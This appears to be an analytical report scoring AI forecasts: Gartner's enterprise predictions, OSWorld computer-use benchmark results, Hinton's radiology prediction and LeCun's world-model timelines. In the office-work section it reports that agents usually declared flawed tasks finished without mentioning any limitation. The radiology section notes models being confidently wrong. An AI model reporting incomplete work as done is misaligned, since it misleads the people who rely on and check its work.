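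On a strict count, AI was far from making 15% of work decisions in 2025. In a household survey that Allen cites, 12% of US workers used generative AI at work every day in November 2025. If decisions are spread evenly among workers, AI would have fallen short of 15% even if it had made every decision for those people. Daily use has presumably grown since then, and an agent can act without an employee operating it. But companies also have to let agents act alone. In the Census data, 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help people with tasks. Rapid progress in what agents can do, such as METR has measured, will not make the prediction come true unless more firms let agents act alone.

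### Multimodal and industry-specific models

In September 2024, Gartner predicted that 40% of generative AI solutions would be multimodal by 2027, and explained the term as "text, image, audio and video". The prediction would be hard to meet if a product had to handle all four. But Gartner noted in the same release that many multimodal models handled just two or three kinds of data, which suggests that any two are enough. By that standard, a text tool built on a model that also accepts images arguably qualifies, even if its users only ever type, and the prediction will very likely come true.

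In July 2025, Gartner forecast that 80% of enterprise software would be multimodal by 2030, up from less than 10% in 2024. Progress towards 80% can't be used to score the earlier forecast, because the 2025 figure covers all enterprise software, including products with no generative AI.

Gartner expects more than half of the generative AI models that enterprises use to be specific to an industry or business function by 2027. The share depends on whether one counts models, usage or money. A company with one general model for all its staff and a specialised model for each of twelve departments already exceeds half, at 12 out of 13 models, even if nobody uses the specialised ones. Gartner also predicted in April 2025 that usage of small, task-specific models would be at least three times that of general ones by 2027.

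Gartner estimates 2025 spending at $14.2 billion, of which $1.15 billion, or 8%, goes to specialised models. If spending on specialised and general models kept growing at 2025 rates, specialised models would receive about 18% in 2027. The prediction could therefore come true while general models still received most of the money. The starting share is also uncertain, because Gartner's *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* puts it at about 1% in 2023, whereas the July 2025 release puts it at 1% in 2024.

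### How both 40% predictions can come true

Gartner expects companies to cancel agent projects because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. The only survey it published with the prediction was a January 2025 poll of 3,412 attendees of a Gartner webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said conservatively. The attendees are not a random sample of businesses, and how much they had invested is weak evidence of how many projects they would later cancel.

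The prediction also doesn't specify which projects to count. Suppose companies start 100 projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and cancel 60% of each year's projects a year after they start. By the end of 2027 they will have cancelled 180 out of 700, or 26%, because most of the projects are too new to have been cancelled. Among projects started in 2025 and 2026, the rate is 60%. Fast growth in the number of projects could therefore make the prediction look wrong even if most projects are eventually cancelled.

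Gartner's later surveys suggest that 40% is, if anything, a low estimate of how many projects disappoint. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's finding that about one in five uses of AI succeeds and that 13% of chief information officers see significant or transformational value. But disappointing projects can continue for years. *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) cites Gartner data showing that some companies do not know how to measure a project's success or when to shut it down. These companies may cancel too few projects for Gartner's prediction to come true.

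Companies could cancel 40% of their agent projects even as 40% of applications gain agents. A supplier can add an agent to a product once and offer it to every customer. Each customer must then connect it to company data, check its work and decide whether it is worth the cost. If a customer cancels its project, the application still has an agent.

If both predictions come true, that will be good evidence that putting agents into software is easier than getting companies to depend on them, but it will not show that the use of agents has stalled. If companies start 700 projects over three years, as in the example above, and cancel 45% of them, 385 survive, nearly four times as many as they started in the first year. Measuring the scale-up would require knowing how many projects survive and what work they do. The nearest figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. In a 2026 survey, Gartner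 found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

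## Forecasts for multimodal systems that operate a computer

Forecasts about multimodal systems that operate a computer are easier to score than Gartner's, because many of them use the same test, OSWorld. In this test, an AI agent looks at a computer screen and does small tasks with a mouse and keyboard. The best system passed about 12% of the tasks in April 2024. In a survey that closed in January 2025, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. By July 2026 the record was 90.2%. However, nearly half of the tasks need little use of the screen, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent is good at seeing and clicking.

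### How OSWorld works

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. Each task consists of an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation, and a simulated computer running Linux, often with the right file already open. In the standard setup, the agent receives a screenshot, sends a click or some keystrokes, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until it reports that it has finished. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right final state, regardless of how the agent got there. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done.

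XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks, though testers often leave out eight that need Google Drive. The median task takes six actions, and the computer science students who provided the human baseline needed about two minutes for a typical one. They completed 72.4% of the tasks without having seen them or the software before.

The best AI system at the time, based on GPT-4, scored 12.24%. It worked only from the accessibility tree, a text description of what is on the screen, and did not see the screen itself. By the end of 2024 the record was 24.5%.

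XLANG Lab revised most of OSWorld's tasks in July 2025 and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results up to 7 August, ranks an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first with 90.2%. That agent can write code as well as click. The best result without a separate coding tool was 86.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since then.

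Scores also depend on how many steps the tester allows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Published scores for the same model can therefore differ by 20 points.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part. One question asked participants to predict the best OSWorld score by 31 December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 352 people answered this question, and their median forecast was 60%.

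Although half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, their median forecast for OSWorld was almost 13 points too low. Of their 127 valid 80% intervals for OSWorld, 85.8% contained the outcome, so as a group they were about as uncertain as they should have been.

The size of the error depends on what counts as a score. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The higher figure matches a result by the company Simular, whose agent made ten attempts at each task and then chose one. With a single attempt, the same agent averaged 66.0%, and the best single-attempt result on the official list that year was 67.1%. The question allowed any method, so 72.6% is the right answer, but a rule that allowed only one attempt would have cut the error to 7 points. The choice also mattered to people betting on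 Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which paid out on 70–80%. The uncorrected figure would have fallen in the 60–70% bracket.

Forecasters who answered later did better. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, with an interquartile range of 62.9% to 82.3%. The median was almost exactly right, but only 11 people had contributed, and they had seen five more months of results.

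In the AI Digest survey, people with high forecasts tended to treat OSWorld as an engineering problem that more money and effort would solve. People with low forecasts thought it required multimodal skills, which language models tend to lack. Their forecasts may have been too low even if they were right that models lack these skills, since an agent can do many of the tasks without them.

### Comparison with text and coding benchmarks

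The same people also forecast scores on tests of software engineering, computer security and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 70.0% |
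| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | 76.5% |

A fifth test, RE-Bench, covers machine learning research, and its scores can exceed 1. The median forecast was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13.

Measured in log-odds, the forecast was 0.57 too low for OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 0.55 too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, so the two errors were about the same size. Computer use looks harder to predict in percentage points, partly because that scale treats all points equally. Near the top of a test, each further point removes a larger share of the remaining failures, and log-odds allow for this. The error was larger for Cybench, a hacking test, at 1.03. Some forecasters had expected AI companies not to publish high scores on it because these would attract scrutiny.

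The good result on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

The 13-point miss on OSWorld is respectable, since other groups have underestimated benchmark scores by much more. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

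### The survey for 2026

AI Digest repeated the exercise with a survey that closed on 25 January 2026, according to Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents forecast, among other things, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year. The index has no upper limit, so forecasters need not worry about a single test running out of hard tasks.

Cotra published a median forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the January record of 154 and growth of 15.5 points a year. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 48% chance to a score between 170 and 180, and their odds imply a slightly higher median of about 172. The question resolves on 31 December.

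Cotra also made forecasts about whole jobs, some of which would require an agent to operate a computer for a long time. She gave about an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, including the invitations, replies, food and budget. She was equally confident that agents still couldn't organise a typical wedding for 100. These tasks are closer to what people want from an office assistant than OSWorld's tasks are, but success is much harder to judge because no script exists to check it.

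### Extending a score that cannot pass 100%

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, defends the use of benchmark trends to predict AI capabilities. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI sees no compelling reason for this growth to stop before 2030. Once a benchmark score has begun to rise with computing power, it usually keeps rising predictably. Existing benchmarks therefore give a minimum for what AI will do in 2030. The method cannot be used to date progress on tasks where AI has not yet begun to improve. Epoch AI is less worried about developers tuning their models to popular tests when a forecast covers several years, because developers did the same with earlier benchmarks, and the models that solved them had still become more capable.

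A percentage cannot rise exponentially or along a straight line for ever. A common choice is therefore the logistic curve, here as a function of time:

S(t) = C ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

S is the score at time t, C is the ceiling, m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

ln(S ÷ (C − S)) = k(t − m)

The left-hand side rises along a straight line, so once a forecaster has chosen C, two scores are enough to determine k and m.

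The record score on OSWorld was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% in December 2024. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the score rose from −1.97 to −1.13 over that period, or 0.106 a month. Twelve more months at that rate bring the log-odds to 0.14, which gives a score of 54% in December 2025. The actual score was 72.6%, and the survey's median of 60% was closer to it. A straight line through the same two points gives 43%. An exponential curve gives 69%, the closest of the three curves, but it passes 100% in April 2026.

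The ceiling need not be 100%, because some tasks may be faulty. The table repeats the calculation for lower ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Predicted score in December 2025 | Predicted date of a 90% score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | July 2027 |
| 95% | 53% | January 2028 |
| 92% | 52% | September 2028 |
| 90% | 52% | Never |

The choice of ceiling barely affects the prediction for 2025, but it shifts the predicted date of a 90% score by more than a year, or means that the forecast never reaches 90%. Early scores provide very little information about the ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate it another way, such as by inspecting the tasks. Noise in the early scores is a bigger problem for near-term predictions. If the first record had been 10% instead of 12.24%, the prediction for December 2025 would have been 62%.

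All of these dates were too late, since an agent reached 90.2% in July 2026. The log-odds rose almost twice as fast between December 2024 and August 2025 as they had during 2024. Some of that speedup may reflect the July 2025 revision, which corrected tasks that had been unnecessarily hard or impossible. A fit to only the revised version does better. With a ceiling of 100%, extrapolating from the records of 60.8% in August 2025 and 72.6% in December 2025 gives 87% for late July 2026, three points below the actual record.

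### What the tasks measure

Epoch AI examined every OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short programs. One such task is to fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of Python can do. An agent that passed all the tasks in both groups and only half of the others would score 72.5%, about the same as the 2025 record and the human baseline.

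About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the user says the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the grading script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script also requires a time of noon, which isn't in the instruction. Scores can still exceed 90%, as the record just has, because agents can pass a faulty task when the script is too lenient and because XLANG Lab keeps repairing tasks.

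Other instructions are ambiguous. When the user asks to "align" a text box to the right, the agent must guess whether to move the box or the words inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about some of these cases. Interpreting vague requests is useful in an office, but it is a different skill from using a computer. Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live websites, which may change at any time.

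A script that checks only the final state also can't show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and grades each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% this way, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent that takes an unexpected route may skip a subgoal and still produce the right file, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did worse work than OSWorld suggests.

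### What a solved benchmark implies for office work

A near-perfect OSWorld score would mean that an agent can do simple tasks that take a few minutes in common Linux programs. Most offices use Microsoft's programs, but agents now do well there too. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and could not run code or read the files directly, which rules out the shortcut that weakens OSWorld as evidence. Three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98%. People who doubted in early 2025 that language models would acquire the necessary visual skills were wrong, at least for tasks of this size.

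Most of the remaining mistakes come from misreading the screen, and agents rarely detect them. Across all the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An employer therefore still needs someone to check the figures, and checking a two-minute task may take as long as doing it.

Using the screen is also expensive. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 when it could edit the files with code, and the leading models scored two or three points higher with code. Companies that can give an agent direct access to their files will probably do so, and have it use the screen only for programs it can't access any other way.

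Agents still fail to complete many longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate benchmark, also from XLANG Lab, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 leads the results listed in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, completing 44.3% of the tasks in full. It averages 77.7% when each task earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, so it earns about 60% of the credit on the tasks it fails. An office could perhaps use a partly finished report if someone can identify which parts are finished.

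## Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have worked with AI for longer than office workers have, so their profession shows over a longer period what happens after a model does well on a benchmark. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and said people should stop training them. The ten years ended in November 2026. AI now matches radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding cancer on mammograms, but it still did worse overall in a 2026 test on many kinds of hard cases. The US has about 10% more radiologists than a decade ago, and employers are struggling to fill vacancies.

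### What Hinton claimed

Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years, though it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the statement to 24 November 2016, and Data Skeptic places it at a conference on machine learning and markets. Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and that nobody objected.

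Hinton's statement contains a claim about capability (AI will read images better than radiologists), a claim about jobs (radiologists will have little work left) and a piece of advice (stop training radiologists). Only the capability claim has a date. The jobs claim doesn't follow from the capability claim, because a hospital may have reasons to keep a radiologist who reads images less well than a machine.

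Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists needs even more support, because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Training takes five or six years in the US, so a doctor who began in 2017 would have finished in about 2022 and had a short career in radiology if Hinton was right. Hospitals that followed his advice would have had to wait five or six years for replacements if he was wrong.

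Hinton gave no resolution criterion for "do better". Before the deadline, a commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed testing whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, ignoring any legal requirement for a trained doctor. That test is stricter than Hinton's claim, since some radiologists also perform procedures on patients. A fairer test of the capability claim is whether AI reads images better than radiologists do.

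### AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence on a narrow task comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 105,915 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

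| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The third row is calculated from the first two, as 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings, and that 12% difference was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them sooner may have helped these women, or it may have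 led to treatment for tumours that would never have harmed them. Encouragingly, ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer over the next two years.

Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* explains that about 90% of the mammograms were read by one radiologist each. With two readings for the rest, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of about 45%. In Denmark's national programme, AI cut the workload by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, although that comparison was not randomised.

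A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so the trial didn't test whether AI is better than a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, reports on another Swedish study that did, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% interval of 93% to 104%. Two radiologists usually find more cancers than one does, so the software was probably better than a typical radiologist working alone.

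Results also depend on how researchers measure radiologists' performance. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists reading mammograms for a study, but was about equal to them when compared with the decisions radiologists had made during real screening. For mammograms, then, Hinton's claim was at least roughly right by the ten-year limit.

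### General-purpose models on hard cases

Radiologists read mammograms mainly to check for breast cancer, but in a hospital they read scans of every part of the body and often don't know in advance what they are looking for. General-purpose multimodal models can attempt all of these scans and have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five of them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's newest model scored 51%.

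The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also asks how confident the reader is. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a reader stakes n points on a diagnosis that has probability p of being right, the expected score is

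n × p − n × (1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

so answering pays only when p is above 50%. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match the model.

The best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. The models did worse overall mainly because many of them gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence. This matters in a hospital because a doctor can safely hand routine cases to a machine only if it flags the ones it can't handle.

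Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 real patients and found another weakness. The models tended to stop searching an image after finding one abnormality. Radiologists make this mistake too, and the study didn't compare how often they and the models make it. The researchers also chose cases that would mislead a model relying on familiar patterns. Neither test measures performance on routine scans, where AI may well do better.

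Specialised systems are also becoming broader. In September 2026 *Science* published a general medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) describes it as the first expert-level model of its kind. For radiology as a whole, Hinton's five-year and ten-year dates were both wrong, though the ten-year date may turn out to have missed by only a small margin.

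### Jobs, vacancies and pay

Hinton's claim about jobs was much less accurate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, a fifth of them more than 60 days old. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400.

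The number of radiologists is weak evidence on its own, because it depends on how many trainees hospitals accepted five or six years earlier. Pay and vacancies respond faster, and they suggest that demand has outgrown supply. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from a company that sells radiology AI, cites Royal College of Radiologists figures that show a similar problem in Britain, where demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 and the number of radiologists by 4.7%.

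This evidence does not rule out an effect of AI on employment. An ageing population and wider health insurance increased demand in the US, and hospitals might, without AI, have wanted even more radiologists.

Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. If US hospitals had accepted no new trainees after 2016, the last existing trainees would have qualified in about 2022. If 3% of radiologists then retired each year, the workforce would have shrunk by 11% by 2026. Meanwhile, caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In fact, radiology is still among the most competitive specialties for young doctors to enter, and the American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, which is less than 1% a year.

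### From an accurate model to less human work

Most radiology software does one job. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In tests on outside data it had an AUC of 89%, meaning it scored a random patient with cancer higher than a random patient without it 89% of the time. But a radiologist must still check the same scan for everything else. Breast screening is unusual because the task is narrow and because Sweden pays for two readings, one of which AI can replace, whereas American clinics normally pay for only one.

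The US Food and Drug Administration has already approved narrow AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. But approval to assist a doctor does not allow a tool to work alone, and it is unclear who would be liable if AI working alone missed a tumour. Payment rules are a firmer barrier. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read, so even a perfect model can't remove the radiologist from those scans.

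Checking a model's work also takes time, especially since AI makes some mistakes that a person would not, as the radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine. Doctors may also get worse at checking. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. They found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%.

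Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. If reading takes up a share s of their time and AI makes it k times as fast, the same workload takes

(1 − s) + s ÷ k

of the original time. With s = 60% and k = 2, that is 70%, and even instant reading would leave 40%. Current savings can be much smaller. The start-up Rad AI says its software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift.

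Finally, hospitals may use the time saved to do more scans. Hinton now gives this as his first reason for having been wrong, arguing that AI makes reading cheaper, so people get more scans. But the lower price alone probably wouldn't increase demand enough to keep radiologists as busy reading scans as before. Suppose reading is 30% of the cost of a scan and AI halves the cost of reading. The scan then costs 15% less, but the number of scans would have to double. That requires a price elasticity of about 4, meaning that each 1% fall in price increases demand by roughly 4%, which would be extraordinary for medical care.

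A backlog is a more plausible explanation. If patients are already waiting because there are too few radiologists, faster reading lets hospitals do more scans at the same price until the queue is gone or something else runs short. In the San Francisco Bay Area, hospitals could run short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the area has about 600 fewer technologists than is normal for a labour market of its size.

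### How Hinton revised the forecast

Hinton has revised the forecast at least twice. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Limiting the forecast to image analysis fits his claim that deep learning would do better, but it removes the basis for his advice to stop training radiologists, since they do more than analyse images.

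In June 2026, Hinton called the forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) and said he had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. But he also said that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists. Because he gave no new date, we can't calculate a slip rate or name a year by which the revised forecast could be proven wrong.

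### What the case shows about other professions

Radiology is a clear counterexample to the idea that jobs soon disappear once AI masters a profession's best-known task. Anyone forecasting the effects of a vertical system in another field, such as law, should ask how much of the job the system covers, who must sign off on the work, who pays for it and whether customers would want more of it. Installing the software is only a first step, as it is for the business agents in Gartner's forecasts.

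Herpfer concludes more broadly that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI makes an extreme leap, but one profession is too little evidence to support that. Suppose AI eliminates most jobs in either 20% or 60% of the professions whose main task it masters, and the two rates seem equally likely. Radiology has an 80% chance of surviving at the lower rate and a 40% chance at the higher one, so its survival raises the odds of the lower rate only from even to 2 to 1. If payment and liability rules halved the risk to radiologists, the chances are 90% and 70%, and the odds rise only to about 1.3 to 1.

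Radiology is also a selected example, discussed because a famous scientist made a confident forecast about it that failed. A correct forecast about a less prestigious job might have attracted less attention. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre workers, because cheaper calls won't make people complain about their bills much more often. His interviewer replied that when AI handles the simple requests, companies let staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Call centres have no equivalent of Medicare's rule about the final read, so what happens there will give a better idea of how much the rules protected radiologists.

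Even for radiologists, the evidence from the past ten years is mostly about narrow software. General-purpose models did worse than trainees on hard cases as recently as September 2025, so employers have had little time to react to models that come close to a specialist's accuracy.

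## Forecasts of when world models will be mature

Unlike Hinton's forecast about radiologists, most forecasts about world models, the learned models that predict how an environment will change, don't name a task on which AI and people can be compared. In January 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted that a new kind of AI, built around such models, would displace language models within three to five years. A foundation in Geneva expects significant advances in about ten years. Neither LeCun nor the foundation explains how to recognise a mature world model. In late 2026 Google DeepMind's newest world model could keep an invented world running for about a minute, less than the previous version could. Driverless taxis have spread without a mature world model.

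### How a world model works

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video that responds to a player. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe the steps. An encoder compresses each frame into a much smaller set of numbers. A second network predicts the next set from the earlier ones and the player's action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture:

zₜ = E(xₜ)

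ẑₜ₊₁ = F(z₁, …, zₜ, aₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(ẑₜ₊₁)

Here x is a frame, z is its compressed form and a is the action. The model adds the predicted frame to the history and repeats the cycle. If the picture shows a robot in a forest, the model has to infer that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees.

Genie generates each frame from its own earlier output, as a language model does with words, whereas ordinary video generators produce a whole clip at once. Genie's mistakes therefore accumulate. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, or 1,440 a minute. Assume that every frame has the same small chance of permanently spoiling the world, for example by erasing a door. For the world to have even odds of lasting a minute, that chance must be about 1 in 2,100. For even odds of lasting an hour, it must be about 1 in 125,000.

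LeCun thinks that predicting pictures is a mistake. A language model can give a probability to every word in the dictionary, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has no decoder. It encodes both the present and the future, and training makes the distance between the predicted and actual features as small as possible:

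‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

In a film of a windy street, the features can record that a cyclist is approaching and leave out the position of every leaf. Fortune (2026) describes this as working at a higher level of abstraction, closer to objects and concepts. An encoder that gives the same output for every picture makes the distance zero but learns nothing, so training needs a safeguard against this.

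A JEPA model can plan without generating images. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, as a technical example of LeCun's approach. The version for robots starts from a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. It simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to the photograph's. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans.

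The two designs are more similar than LeCun's criticism suggests. Genie also predicts compressed numbers, though they must hold enough detail to redraw the leaves. It generates one plausible future instead of listing all possible ones. That is enough for a game, but to decide whether to overtake, a self-driving car must also estimate how likely the other futures are, which would take many samples.

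### The dated claims

| Published | Claim | Date | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, LeCun | A new kind of AI architecture emerges | 2028–2030 | His own research plan, and the limits of language models |
| January 2025, LeCun | Language models are no longer the central part of AI systems | By 2030 | The same |
| October 2025, GESDA | Rudimentary world models work with sight, sound and language in simulations | About 2030 | Consultation with researchers |
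| October 2025, GESDA | Agents have richer world models and plan in open-ended tasks | About 2035 | The same |
| October 2025, GESDA | Robots have human-like abilities | About 2050 | The same |

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made two separate forecasts at a town hall in Davos, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He predicted that a new architecture would emerge if his group's plan succeeded on the timetable it hoped for, so a research delay would excuse a miss. He also predicted, without that condition, that language models would be displaced within five years. "Nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", he said, which he then narrowed to using them as the central component. The first forecast could come true without the second, since a new architecture could emerge in 2028 while language models continued to thrive.

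The first of his two grounds was that language models cannot understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or make complex plans. The claims about reasoning and planning now seem wrong. Agents complete software tasks that take a person about a week, according to the METR results described earlier, and that seems to require some planning. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) accepts that AI can write code and win at the mathematics olympiad, but asks why it still can't clear the dinner table. This is a better argument, but it covers only his original claim about the physical world.

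His second ground was a calculation. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has seen as much data as the model has read, even though a person would need several hundred thousand years to read the same text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one second of looking at a wall is almost identical to the next, while a page of a physics textbook is much less repetitive.

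The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) raises a similar worry through a thought experiment about Mary, who gains something from seeing colour that she could not get from reading about it. A language model has less information than Mary, since it has only what people have written about colour, not everything they know. This counts against text-only training, but much less against current multimodal models, which also learn from images and video.

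Neither ground implies a date. The three to five years came from LeCun's hopes for his own research, so the forecast is closer to an announced target than to an extrapolation. He has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, whose $1.03 billion in funding Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a bet against language models. He now has a financial reason to defend the forecast, although he made it before the company existed. There is also some reason to expect a delay, because LeCun said in a published conversation that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

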